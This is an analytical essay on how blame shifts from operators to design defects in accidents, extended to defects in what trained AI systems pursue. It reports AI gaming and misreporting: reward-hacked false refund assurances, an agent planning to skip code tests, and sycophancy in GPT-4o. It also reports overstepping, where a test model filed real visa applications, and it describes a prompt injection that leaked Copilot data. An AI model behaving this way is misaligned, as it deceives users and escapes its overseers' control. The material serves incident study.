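# How hidden design defects were acknowledged after operators were blamed, and whether the same routes exist for AI objectives

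## Operator error, design defects and what it means to acknowledge one

When a machine injures or kills someone, an inquiry has to decide how much of the cause lay with the operator and how much with the machine. Inquiries tend to blame the operator at first. In a number of well-documented cases, evidence of a design flaw emerged later, sometimes years later, and a body with the authority to do so accepted it. These reversals are relevant to artificial intelligence because an AI system's behaviour comes largely from training, and a harmful flaw produced by training can be as hard for a user to see as a flaw in a valve or a keypad.

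Suppose a nurse tries to set an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a vein at a steady rate, to 5 millilitres an hour. The keypad on this invented model registers a key held slightly too long as two presses, so the pump delivers 55 and the patient dies. The hospital sees an entry of 55 in the pump's log and concludes that the nurse typed the wrong rate.

The hospital's conclusion is an *operator-error verdict*, a formal or public finding that the person using or supervising a machine caused the harm. The keypad has a *design defect*, a flaw in how the product was conceived, which is present in every unit built to that design. (If a single pump had a cracked key, that would be a manufacturing fault, and the pump at the next bed would work properly.) *Acknowledgement* means that the maker, a regulator, a court or an official inquiry accepts that the defect exists. Which of them accepts it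 matters because they work from different evidence and bind different people, and courts also apply their own legal tests.

The log accurately records what the pump registered, but not what the nurse pressed, so the defect itself produced the best evidence against the nurse.

### Why blame reaches the user first

The nurse used the pump shortly before the patient died, but the keypad's timing had been chosen years earlier in another building. *Why digital health fails silently*, a paper on the risks of health software, traces many of those risks to design and implementation decisions that are distant from the ward in both time and organisation. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (Bracco and Ivaldi, 2023), a study of the models that investigators use to explain accidents, describes how such distance distorts a causal account. An investigator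 who works backwards from the injury, one event at a time, looks for events such as a nurse's slip and tends to stop before reaching standing conditions such as two drugs in near-identical packaging.

Hindsight makes an operator's slip look worse, because people who know how an event ended overestimate how predictable it was. Investigators also have time to compare several viewpoints, while the operator may not even have heard the alarm. Bracco and Ivaldi add a "symmetry bias", in which people expect a terrible outcome to have a terrible cause, so an ordinary mistake starts to look like recklessness.

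The maker, meanwhile, holds the drawings, the test results and the complaints from other customers. The verdict also largely determines who pays. The hospital and its insurer are responsible for the death if the nurse erred, but if the keypad is at fault, the maker may be responsible for it, and then for every other pump of that model.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this pattern its best-known name. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas in a *moral crumple zone* a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

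Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument directly showed the operators the cooling water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. When an official report appeared two months later, an Associated Press story led with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design had made it especially hard to control.

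Rules can create the crumple zone before an accident happens. US aviation regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. Elish writes that under the certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Human-factors research has found that people perform badly in such sudden handovers. But if the autopilot hands over on time and the aircraft then crashes, only the pilot can have failed under these standards.

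The concept has limits, most of which Elish acknowledges. She studied mainly American press coverage and public perception, and set legal liability aside. She chose her few cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common it is. She also gives a counterexample in which the press blamed the computer: the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Elish attributes this to timing, because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.

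### How often investigators name the crew

Holden (2009) argued in *People or systems?* that person-centred approaches to safety still prevail in practice, although students now learn that accidents have many interacting causes. Bracco and Ivaldi relay a count, usually credited to Holden, in which pilots or flight crew were deemed the main cause of 26 out of 27 major aviation accidents (96%).

In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson tested and rejected the claim that investigators stop once they have someone to blame. They each independently classified every cause in 114 major accident reports that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, adopted between 1996 and 2004. The table gives their results for the 30 aviation reports and for all 114, with both figures where the two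 analysts differed.

| Type of cause cited | Aviation reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals (operators and maintenance staff) | 70–73% | 59–67% |
| Organisations (companies and regulators) | 63% | 77–83% |
| Equipment (failure, design and manufacture) | 33–37% | 41–46% |

Only 15 or 16 of the 114 reports cited individuals without also citing an organisation. Between 33 and 40 did the reverse.

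The two counts are hard to reconcile. Calling the crew the main cause is a narrower finding than citing any individual, so the narrower count should be lower, but it is more than 20 points higher. The studies must have used different accidents or different readings of the reports, and the 96% is a poor general estimate of how readily investigators blame a crew. Neither count measures how many of the findings against individuals were wrong.

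Where design appears in a report may be more helpful to someone weighing a single verdict. In the 21 highway reports, Holloway and Johnson found human error among the probable causes in 13 or 14 and design in three at most. Design was a contributing factor in 9 to 13. Some of those entries are rightly listed as contributing factors, because they concern missing seat restraints or hard interior surfaces, which made injuries worse but didn't cause the crash. Even so, a reader who stops at "probable cause" will miss most of what the investigators found about the vehicle. *Distribution of Causes in Selected US Aviation Accident Reports*, which covers 1996 to 2003, describes a similar pattern for management and regulation, which the reports mention often, but more often as contributing factors than as probable causes.

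Operator-error verdicts are sometimes right. In one of the highway reports, a motorcoach driver fell asleep at the wheel after what the NTSB called a "deliberate failure to obtain adequate rest". The coach also lacked passenger restraints, but that does not excuse him. After a Comair airliner crashed in Kentucky, NTSB board member Deborah Hersman wrote that the system around the pilots had "multiple holes", but none significant enough to "eclipse the actions of the pilots as the probable cause" (Insurance Journal, *Official Blames Safety Flaws in U.S. Aviation System for Comair Crash*, 2007).

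FlightGlobal's *Association says safety board overlooks human factors* reports a letter in which the president of the US Air Line Pilots Association accused the NTSB of favouring "the easy route" of citing crew error. The union has an interest in defending its members, but Hersman, who had no such interest, also wanted the board to take a more comprehensive view of primary causes. Bracco and Ivaldi relay the opposite concern, that safety science may have moved too far towards explanations in which nobody is accountable.

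### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

In the pump example, the hospital might later withdraw the verdict. An engineer might show the defect by holding down a key on a test bench and getting 55. The maker might admit the defect or change the design. Each of these can happen without the others, so none of them proves another.

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island documented the design defect but largely left the blame on the operators. Its recommendations made the design of the link between operators and machinery a central concern. Yet early in the same report, as Elish notes, the commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident to a minor incident if not for human failures.

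A design change did little to settle whether the aircraft's design or its crew was to blame for the crash of Air France Flight 447, which went down in the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall from which they never recovered. Airbus already knew that this model's sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. The French investigators found that the accident began with the frozen sensors, and they listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew among the causes, along with training and communication. They still concluded that the crew's responses ultimately brought the aircraft down, and American news outlets led their coverage with the pilots.

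New sensors would have removed the trigger but left two other problems. The stall warning stopped when the nose rose so far that the computer rejected the reading, and sounded again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Also, neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls.

A law can also change a design without clearing the workers already blamed for accidents. *The Reasons for Accidents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, cites an example from Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies system safety. In one seven-year period of the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 railroad workers died and 170,000 suffered disabling injuries while coupling trains. Managers blamed worker error until coupling by hand was outlawed.

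Clearing an operator of blame does not prove that the design was defective. The hospital might clear the nurse because nobody can establish which keys the nurse pressed, without anyone having tested the keypad. A manufacturer can pay a settlement without admitting anything, or correct a fault in the next version and call it an improvement. The claim that a company "fixed the problem" therefore leaves open whether anyone demonstrated a defect, who accepted the demonstration, and what happened to the person first blamed.

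### Defects in what an AI system pursues

An engineer can point to the line in the pump's software that sets the keypad's timing, but can rarely point to anything so definite in a modern AI system. The developer chooses a measure of success, and training adjusts the system over many attempts towards whatever scores well on it. The *AI objective* is the result that the trained system's behaviour reliably works towards, which may differ from what the developer meant to train.

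A developer might train an airline's refund assistant on the ratings customers give at the end of each chat, when they can't yet tell whether the refund has been made. Confidently assuring customers that the refund is on its way earns a high rating whether or not it is true, and takes less work than issuing the refund. An assistant that learns to give false assurances is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the training or test measure without doing the intended task. If training has left it pursuing good ratings when the developer intended completed refunds, and customers lose money as a result, it has an *objective defect*, a harmful mismatch between the AI objective and the developer's intention that arises in training. Every copy of the trained assistant has the defect, just as every pump of that model has the same keypad.

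One false assurance does not prove any of this. The assistant may have misread a booking. The airline may have connected it to the wrong database, which would be a *misconfiguration*, an error in how someone set the system up rather than a fault in the system itself. The company may also reply that the customer used the service improperly, one of several forms that blame takes in AI cases. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence about the assistant's training and its behaviour across many conversations, but the customer has only one conversation.

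Elish's distinction between two kinds of failure helps explain why such a defect could stay hidden. The Therac-25 failed to do what its designers intended. At Three Mile Island, on her reading, the system performed as designed, and the trouble lay in how people had designed and maintained it. The refund assistant has features of both, because nothing in it has broken and it does what training rewarded, yet the developer never intended the result. A check for malfunctions would find none, and people would then suspect the human, much as they do when a certified autopilot hands over control on time.

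### The routes and the questions asked of each

A *route* is a way by which evidence of a defect reaches someone able to overturn an operator-error verdict. Six of them matter most:

- Similar accidents happen to different operators in different places, until personal error stops being a likely explanation for all of them.
- Investigators who do not answer to the maker examine the accident and publish what they find.
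- Someone makes the machine fail again under controlled conditions, or finds the fault by examining the machine itself.
- A court orders the maker to hand over internal records.
- People who work or used to work for the company describe what it knew.
- Journalists and outside researchers collect cases, or test the product themselves.

Four questions apply to each route for AI: does it exist now, what evidence can it reach, what blocks it, and has it yet exposed a defect in what a system was trained to pursue? The last question is deliberately narrow, because an inquiry can uncover a security hole or a careless set-up in an AI product without establishing what training taught the system to pursue.

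## What must be shown to move the blame from the user to the design

To overturn the verdict against the nurse, someone has to show that the pump, rather than its user, caused the wrong dose. The basic way to show this is by comparison. In 1967 the American social psychologist Harold Kelley proposed that people explain behaviour by noticing what varies with it. His *covariation test* was a theory of everyday judgement, but investigators can deliberately make the same comparisons.

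### Comparing operators, machines and occasions

Kelley's model uses three kinds of information, which translate into questions about an accident:

- Consensus: do other people fail in the same way with this machine?
- Distinctiveness: does this person fail only with this machine, and not with others that do the same job?
- Consistency: does the failure recur under the same conditions?

If the answer to all three is yes, the machine is the likely cause. If only this nurse makes such errors, and makes them repeatedly on every brand of pump, the cause is probably the nurse. A failure that never recurs suggests a cause specific to that occasion, such as an interruption halfway through typing.

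McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested the model on Yale undergraduates. A group of 64 read short statements such as "John laughs at the comedian", along with information on whether other people laughed (consensus), whether John laughed at other comedians and whether he had laughed at this one before. Each kind of information significantly changed the cause that the students chose. McArthur noted that, because the students were given the information, the method could not show whether people look for it unprompted. Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*, a summary of the wider research, reports that people use consensus information least and give too much weight to character. These habits could lead an accident inquiry to miss a design defect, because the experience of other operators reveals a fault present in every unit.

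Before blaming the design, an investigator has to compare more than one hospital and more than one pump of the same model. Nurses at a single hospital may all make the same mistake because the hospital trained them badly, and a single pump may fail for everyone because it has a cracked key.

Rare defects are harder to prove. Suppose a keypad doubles one entry in 10,000, and a ward of 20 nurses makes 50 entries a day. The ward will see a doubled entry about every 200 days, and each nurse will have one about every 11 years. An investigator who looked only at that ward might find no colleague who remembered the problem and no repeat by the same nurse, and wrongly conclude that the nurse had slipped.

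### Would another operator have done the same?

In 1995, Johnston, a human-factors specialist and training captain at Aer Lingus, proposed a thought experiment that needs no accident statistics. It involves imagining someone from the same work area, with comparable qualifications and experience, in place of the person involved, and judging whether the replacement would probably have behaved differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If not, Johnston argued, blaming the individual only obscures weaknesses in the system.

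Employers have written this *substitution test* into their procedures for handling errors. At Vietnam Airlines, peers decide whether someone equally motivated, competent and qualified could have made the same error. If so, the person who made it is likely to be blameless. If not, the airline looks for causes such as insufficient training before it considers negligence. The incident guide of EPUT, an NHS trust in England, also covers cases where the person missed training that peers received, or where senior staff failed to supervise. The guide advises that action against the individual alone is unlikely to be appropriate in any of these cases.

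The substitution test is better at clearing a person than at identifying a defect. If any competent nurse would have ended up with 55, the cause might be the keypad, poor lighting or an illegible prescription. To limit hindsight bias, the investigator should describe the situation to the peers without saying how it ended.

With an AI system, an investigator can also make the opposite substitution by giving the user's exact words to an earlier version of the system or to a rival model.

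### What a US court asks about a design

A design can cause injuries without being legally defective. Kitchen knives cut people, for example, but a knife has to be sharp to be useful. US product liability law varies by state, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the judges, lawyers and academics of the American Law Institute. Under its rule, a claimant generally has to show that a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts apply a *risk-utility test*, weighing the harm the alternative would prevent against its added cost, any loss of usefulness and any new hazards.

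An engineer might propose that the pump's keypad register one press each time a finger lifts, however long the key was held down. If the change cost $3 a pump across 20,000 pumps, or $60,000 in all, and prevented one fatal overdose every two years, the maker would struggle to defend the old keypad. Requiring nurses to confirm every entry would be a more doubtful improvement, because after confirming hundreds of correct entries they may stop reading the prompt.

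Some states use a consumer-expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows claimants to use either this test or a risk-benefit test. Under the risk-benefit test, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps claimants when the maker holds most of the engineering records.

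The maker can still be liable even if the nurse contributed to the harm. A maker has to allow for *foreseeable misuse*, meaning improper use it could reasonably have expected. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that a carmaker need not design for collisions because cars are not meant to collide. Any maker of keypads should likewise expect people to hold keys down too long. A user's carelessness can still reduce the damages, and a use that no maker could have anticipated can defeat the claim.

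Foreseeability matters for AI because developers often raise a *misuse defence*, arguing that the user's prohibited or improper use caused the harm. OpenAI did so in the Raine case, a lawsuit over the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. Forbidding a use in the terms of service does not show that the use was unforeseeable, and may be evidence that the company foresaw it.

A company may also argue that a chatbot is not a product, since these rules were developed for physical goods. If a court applies them, the alternative design might be an earlier version of the model or a different measure of success in training. The claimant would not have to prove what the system's objective was, so a court could find a chatbot's design defective without establishing a defect in its objective.

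### Five explanations of a harmful act by an AI system

An AI system's failure can have at least five competing explanations: the user misused the system, a third party attacked it, someone configured it wrongly, it lacked the ability to do the task, or training gave it a harmful objective. A choice between blaming the user and blaming the design is too coarse to separate these.

Official categories do not always separate misuse from malfunction. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes one category for attacks on AI systems and another for "misuse or malfunction". A criminal's use of a model to help build a bioweapon therefore falls into the same category as reward hacking and *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to please or agree with people at the expense of honesty. This grouping may suit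 a responder who has to limit the harm whatever its source, but it does not help to decide who was at fault.

| Explanation | Evidence that favours it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| User misuse | The user asked for the harmful act or worked to get round refusals | Ordinary users with ordinary requests get the same result |
| Attack by a third party | The system read hostile instructions, or someone tampered with its training | The act recurs after the investigator removes the hostile material |
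| Misconfiguration | The system had the wrong permissions, instructions, data or connections | The act recurs in a correct set-up |
| Lack of capability | Errors go in many directions, and become rarer with clearer information or a stronger model | The system does the task properly when a shortcut earns nothing |
| Objective defect | Errors lean towards what training rewarded, across many users and set-ups | Changing the training reward makes no difference to the behaviour |

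*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that investigators test such explanations using the system's activity logs, documentation of how the developer built it, access to the system itself, and information about the tools it used. Public incident databases rarely contain this material because reporting is voluntary and the records can be sensitive.

Logs matter most when an outside attacker may be to blame. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides commands in something the system will read. Ezell and colleagues describe how security researchers used an email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal sensitive information without its user's knowledge. A log of only the user's requests would not have included the email. Even when there was an attack, the design may still be partly at fault, because the developer may have done too little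 to screen incoming text.

Instructions can also come from inside the company. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues trace this to a change in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Many users saw the same failure, so the consensus comparison would have pointed to the design. But the cause was an instruction that xAI could delete, and the failure did not require a flaw in Grok's training.

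A set-up error can expose other problems without explaining them. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a security company's co-founder, discusses tests in which Anthropic's models reached real organisations' systems. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Anthropic mainly blamed operational failures and the software surrounding the models. That explanation is good if a model had no reason to doubt its instructions. If the logs showed that it had recognised a target as real and carried on, the wrong connection would explain how it reached the target but not why it continued. Running several models in the same faulty set-up would help separate these causes, because the set-up could not account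 for differences in their behaviour.

Lack of capability and an objective defect are the hardest two causes to tell apart. Suppose a reviewer finds 100 false statements about refunds from the airline's refund assistant. If about half promise refunds that nobody issued and half deny refunds that went through, the assistant is probably just unreliable. If 97 are false promises, the errors are mostly of the kind that customer ratings would encourage. The reviewer still has to check the database, because one that marked refunds as paid too early would produce the same pattern. If the database is correct, and the assistant reports refunds accurately when asked to write an internal audit note, lack of capability becomes a poor explanation. Training records could then show whether false promises had earned higher ratings.

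A model's *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers, sometimes contains more direct evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. They also cite a finding that penalising models for such reasoning can teach them to hide the behaviour, so an innocent-looking chain of thought does not rule out a fault in the model.

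Randomness makes all these checks harder. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. If a harmful act occurs in 2% of runs, 50 reruns will miss it about 36% of the time (0.98^50). An investigator would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Developers who say they could not reproduce a failure should therefore report how many times they tried.

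### The federal definitions of October 2026

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) have since officially defined some of these events in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. Its title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order directed agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

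A *control incident* is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits, explicit or implicit, define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. The operator is whoever directs the agent and sets its limits, usually the developer during training and testing. An event can be a control incident even if it harms nobody outside the company. A *near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

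An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies treat an act as instructed if it results from a prompt injection or from a backdoor that someone deliberately planted in a model. Such an act cannot be the primary cause of a control incident.

NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

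These definitions separate attacks from other causes, but not the other causes from one another. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) discusses a case that Anthropic disclosed. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the live site, and Hoefer thinks the case looks a lot like a control incident.

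A misconfiguration, a lack of capability or a defective objective could each explain those applications. The test had a broken page and a route to the live internet. The model may not have understood that the forms differed, or training may have rewarded completed tasks so heavily that the model pursued completion wherever it could. The agencies say that a control incident can involve an agent exploiting a misconfiguration introduced by human error. The case could therefore still count as a control incident despite the broken page, but that classification would not establish why the model acted as it did.

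The definitions also depend on what the attacker directed, but they give no method for dividing a sequence with mixed causes. For example, an injected command might start an agent on a harmful course that the agent then extends well beyond what the attacker asked for. It is also not settled how large an action must be to count as "significant", and the agencies list severity scores as future work.

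The practices would help establish causes if developers followed them. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists the evidence that the agencies want developers to preserve, including logs, reasoning traces, rejected actions, the model itself and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An investigator could test the checkpoints in sequence to find when a behaviour appeared and what the developer had changed by then. Hoefer adds that the guidance calls for root-cause analysis. But the developer decides whether to follow any of it, and would normally do the analysis itself.

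An AI system can also have a defect in its objective without causing a control incident. A chatbot that flatters people bypasses no security measure and may only produce text. NIST may eventually cover such cases in separate guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a document on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work.

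### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT since May 2024, and it finished the next day. Users soon noticed sudden, excessive flattery, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). The company later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

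The covariation test clearly points to the update as the cause, rather than the users. Many people saw the same behaviour within days, they had not seen it to the same degree in the previous version, and it recurred until OpenAI reversed the update. The update and its reversal worked as an informal experiment, because millions of users kept their habits while the model changed and then changed back. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced.

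Most of the rival explanations fit badly. The behaviour spread with the company's own release, so misuse or an outside attack is unlikely to be the general cause. Lack of ability is also a weak explanation, because the previous version had given more balanced answers. The Sunday night change is only weak evidence that the system prompt was at fault, since new instructions can suppress a habit that came from training, and OpenAI still went on to replace the whole model.

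OpenAI published two accounts of what caused GPT‑4o's sycophancy. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a blog post on 2 May, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), who had called the first account "relatively thin", welcomed the second and likened it to a good engineering report on a service outage.

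The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI takes a model trained on a large body of data and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the trained model behaves.

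The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had looked beneficial individually, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

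OpenAI's checks before release had several gaps:

- Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release specifically tracked sycophancy.
- Safety tests that could block a release concentrated on direct harm by malicious users.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it.

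The user trial had a weakness because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training. If people rate flattery highly when their ratings are used for training, they will probably do so in a trial too.

Of the five explanations, an objective defect fits best. The model had shifted towards pleasing people, one of the new reward signals pushed in that direction, and OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. The proof is incomplete, however. OpenAI firmly acknowledged the behaviour and its own wrong decision to release the model, but it was much less certain which part of training was responsible. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". Neither account reports the most informative experiment, retraining the model without the new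 signal and comparing the results. Ezell and colleagues treat the explanation as a hypothesis and stress that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

Even so, this acknowledgement took days, while many in earlier technologies took years. Several features of the case probably explain why. The behaviour appeared suddenly, so people could compare the model before and after a known date. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and they could recognise flattery without technical knowledge. OpenAI already held the training records and could restore the old version from its own servers without a recall. It also had no verdict of operator error to overturn, since its accounts did not accuse users of causing the behaviour, and it was not answering for a particular death when it published them.

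Earlier cases of similar harm had none of these advantages. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's second account, describes a *Rolling Stone* article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The commentary says that the April update made this much worse but that the pattern was not new. The earlier conversations were private, and there was no sudden change in the model to compare them against. Anyone who read a single transcript could easily have attributed the delusion to the user alone.

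## Repeated accidents that look alike

Investigators can compare operators only after more than one accident. After a single crash, an inquiry can blame the pilot's tiredness, habits or poor training. If a second pilot, at another airline, has the same accident in the same aircraft model, an inquiry that still blames the pilots has to find a failing in each of them and explain why both failings led to the same result. Repeated accidents have undermined such verdicts in this way, but often only after more people had died.

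### The Comet at Rome and Karachi

The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered passenger service in May 1952. On 26 October that year, a Comet belonging to the airline BOAC began taking off from Ciampino airport in Rome. The captain raised the nose at 75 to 80 knots and pulled back further at 112 knots to lift off. The left wing dropped, the aircraft shook, and it fell back onto its wheels. The aircraft had stopped gaining speed, and the captain suspected the engines had lost thrust. He abandoned the take-off too late to stop on the runway. It hit a mound of earth and slid 270 yards, but all 43 people on board survived.

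Investigators concluded that the captain had raised the nose too far and stalled the wing, so that it lost lift. They noted that the handbook from the manufacturer, de Havilland, warned pilots against this because the aircraft would then accelerate poorly. The warning counted against the captain, but it was also evidence that de Havilland already knew that raising the nose too far could spoil a take-off.

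On 3 March 1953, a Canadian Pacific Airlines Comet failed to leave the ground at Karachi during a night take-off on its delivery flight to Australia. It hit the embankment of a dry canal, killing all 11 people on board. The first explanation was again that the pilot had raised the nose too far.

The captain, airline and airport were different from those at Rome, but the wing design, engine type and handbook were the same. Engineers later established that the wing lost lift when the nose was high and that the engine intakes worked less well then too, which fits the Rome captain's suspicion about thrust. De Havilland reshaped the front edge of the wing, but this did not clear the Rome captain, and accident listings still give pilot error as the cause of that accident.

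The specific similarities between the accidents mattered more than the number of crashes. Comets later broke up in mid-air, twice because of metal fatigue and once in a storm. A count of every Comet lost would have shown that the aircraft was dangerous, but would not have pointed to the wing's behaviour on take-off.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down, and did so again each time the pilots corrected it. ABC News' *Key events in the troubled history of the Boeing 737 Max* notes that Boeing had not told pilots or airlines about MCAS.

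The US House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found in its final report on the aircraft that Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had been quick to blame the Lion Air pilots. Eight days after the crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that described the symptoms and referred pilots to an existing emergency procedure. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither document named MCAS. The FAA had removed the name from its draft and later explained that an unfamiliar term might have confused pilots in an emergency.

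On 27 November, Boeing officials met the American Airlines pilots' union. One official argued that a trained pilot was part of the system and so was the backup if MCAS failed. A union official objected that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". The Boeing officials expected to finish a software fix in about six weeks.

In early December, the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. It predicted that, even with the emergency directive in force, the fleet would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA expected the fleet to grow to 4,800 aircraft and assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would react correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, which works out at one crash every two years, while Good Morning America gives it as about 45 years, or one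 crash every three.

The FAA had already decided that MCAS needed a design change, but it let the aircraft keep flying until the fix, which it expected by July 2019. On 14 February 2019, its officials described the Lion Air crash to two committee chairmen as a "one-off". On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a 737 MAX 8, crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A faulty sensor had again triggered MCAS.

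Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, but the argument about the pilots went on for longer. The House committee found that the FAA still appeared to follow Boeing's lead in blaming the pilots after that crash.

### How likely is a coincidence?

Two crashes can happen by chance, and a short calculation gives a rough idea of how often they would. Assume that accidents occur independently and that the new model is exactly as safe as the average. The expected number of accidents, written λ (lambda), is the number of flights multiplied by the average accident rate. The chance of no accidents is e^(−λ), and the chance of exactly one is λe^(−λ). Subtracting both from 1 gives:

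Chance of two or more = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ)

If λ is 0.1, the chance of two or more accidents is about 0.5%.

Large commercial aircraft averaged 0.18 fatal accidents per million flights in 2019, according to the Dutch consultancy To70 (Claims Journal, 2020). AirlineRatings' *How safe is the Boeing 737?* happens to give the same rate for the generation of 737 before the MAX, but it counts hull losses (aircraft damaged beyond repair) rather than fatal accidents.

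The number of MAX flights is less certain. Statista's *Number of commercial jet fatal hull loss accidents worldwide* puts it below one million. AirlineRatings gives the MAX a rate of 7.21 hull losses per million flights, and two losses at that rate imply only about 280,000 flights.

| MAX flights | Fatal accidents per million flights | Expected accidents (λ) | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
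| 280,000 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.12% |
| 1 million | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 0.29 | 0.29 | 3.5% |

The last row uses a rough rate for 2018, based on the assumption that airlines flew about as much that year as in 2019. To70 counted 13 fatal accidents in 2018 and eight in 2019.

These percentages show how often an aircraft of average safety would have two fatal accidents in that many flights, not the chance that the MAX's design was sound. To estimate that chance, an investigator also needs to consider how common serious defects are and how often a defective aircraft would crash twice.

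Suppose that one new model in 20 has a defect that makes it crash ten times as often as the average. Over a million flights, a defective model would have a 54% chance of two or more fatal accidents, compared with 1.4% for a sound one. Two or more such accidents would raise the probability of a defect from 5% to about 66%. That would justify grounding the aircraft while engineers looked for the cause, but it would not identify the cause.

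### Three ways to misread a pattern

The calculation assumes that someone chose the aircraft model before it crashed. In practice, people notice a model because it has crashed twice. If 30 equally safe models each flew a million flights, the chance that at least one would have two fatal accidents would be about 35%. The same problem arises when someone defines "similar" after seeing both accidents, because almost any two crashes have something in common, such as the weather or the time of day.

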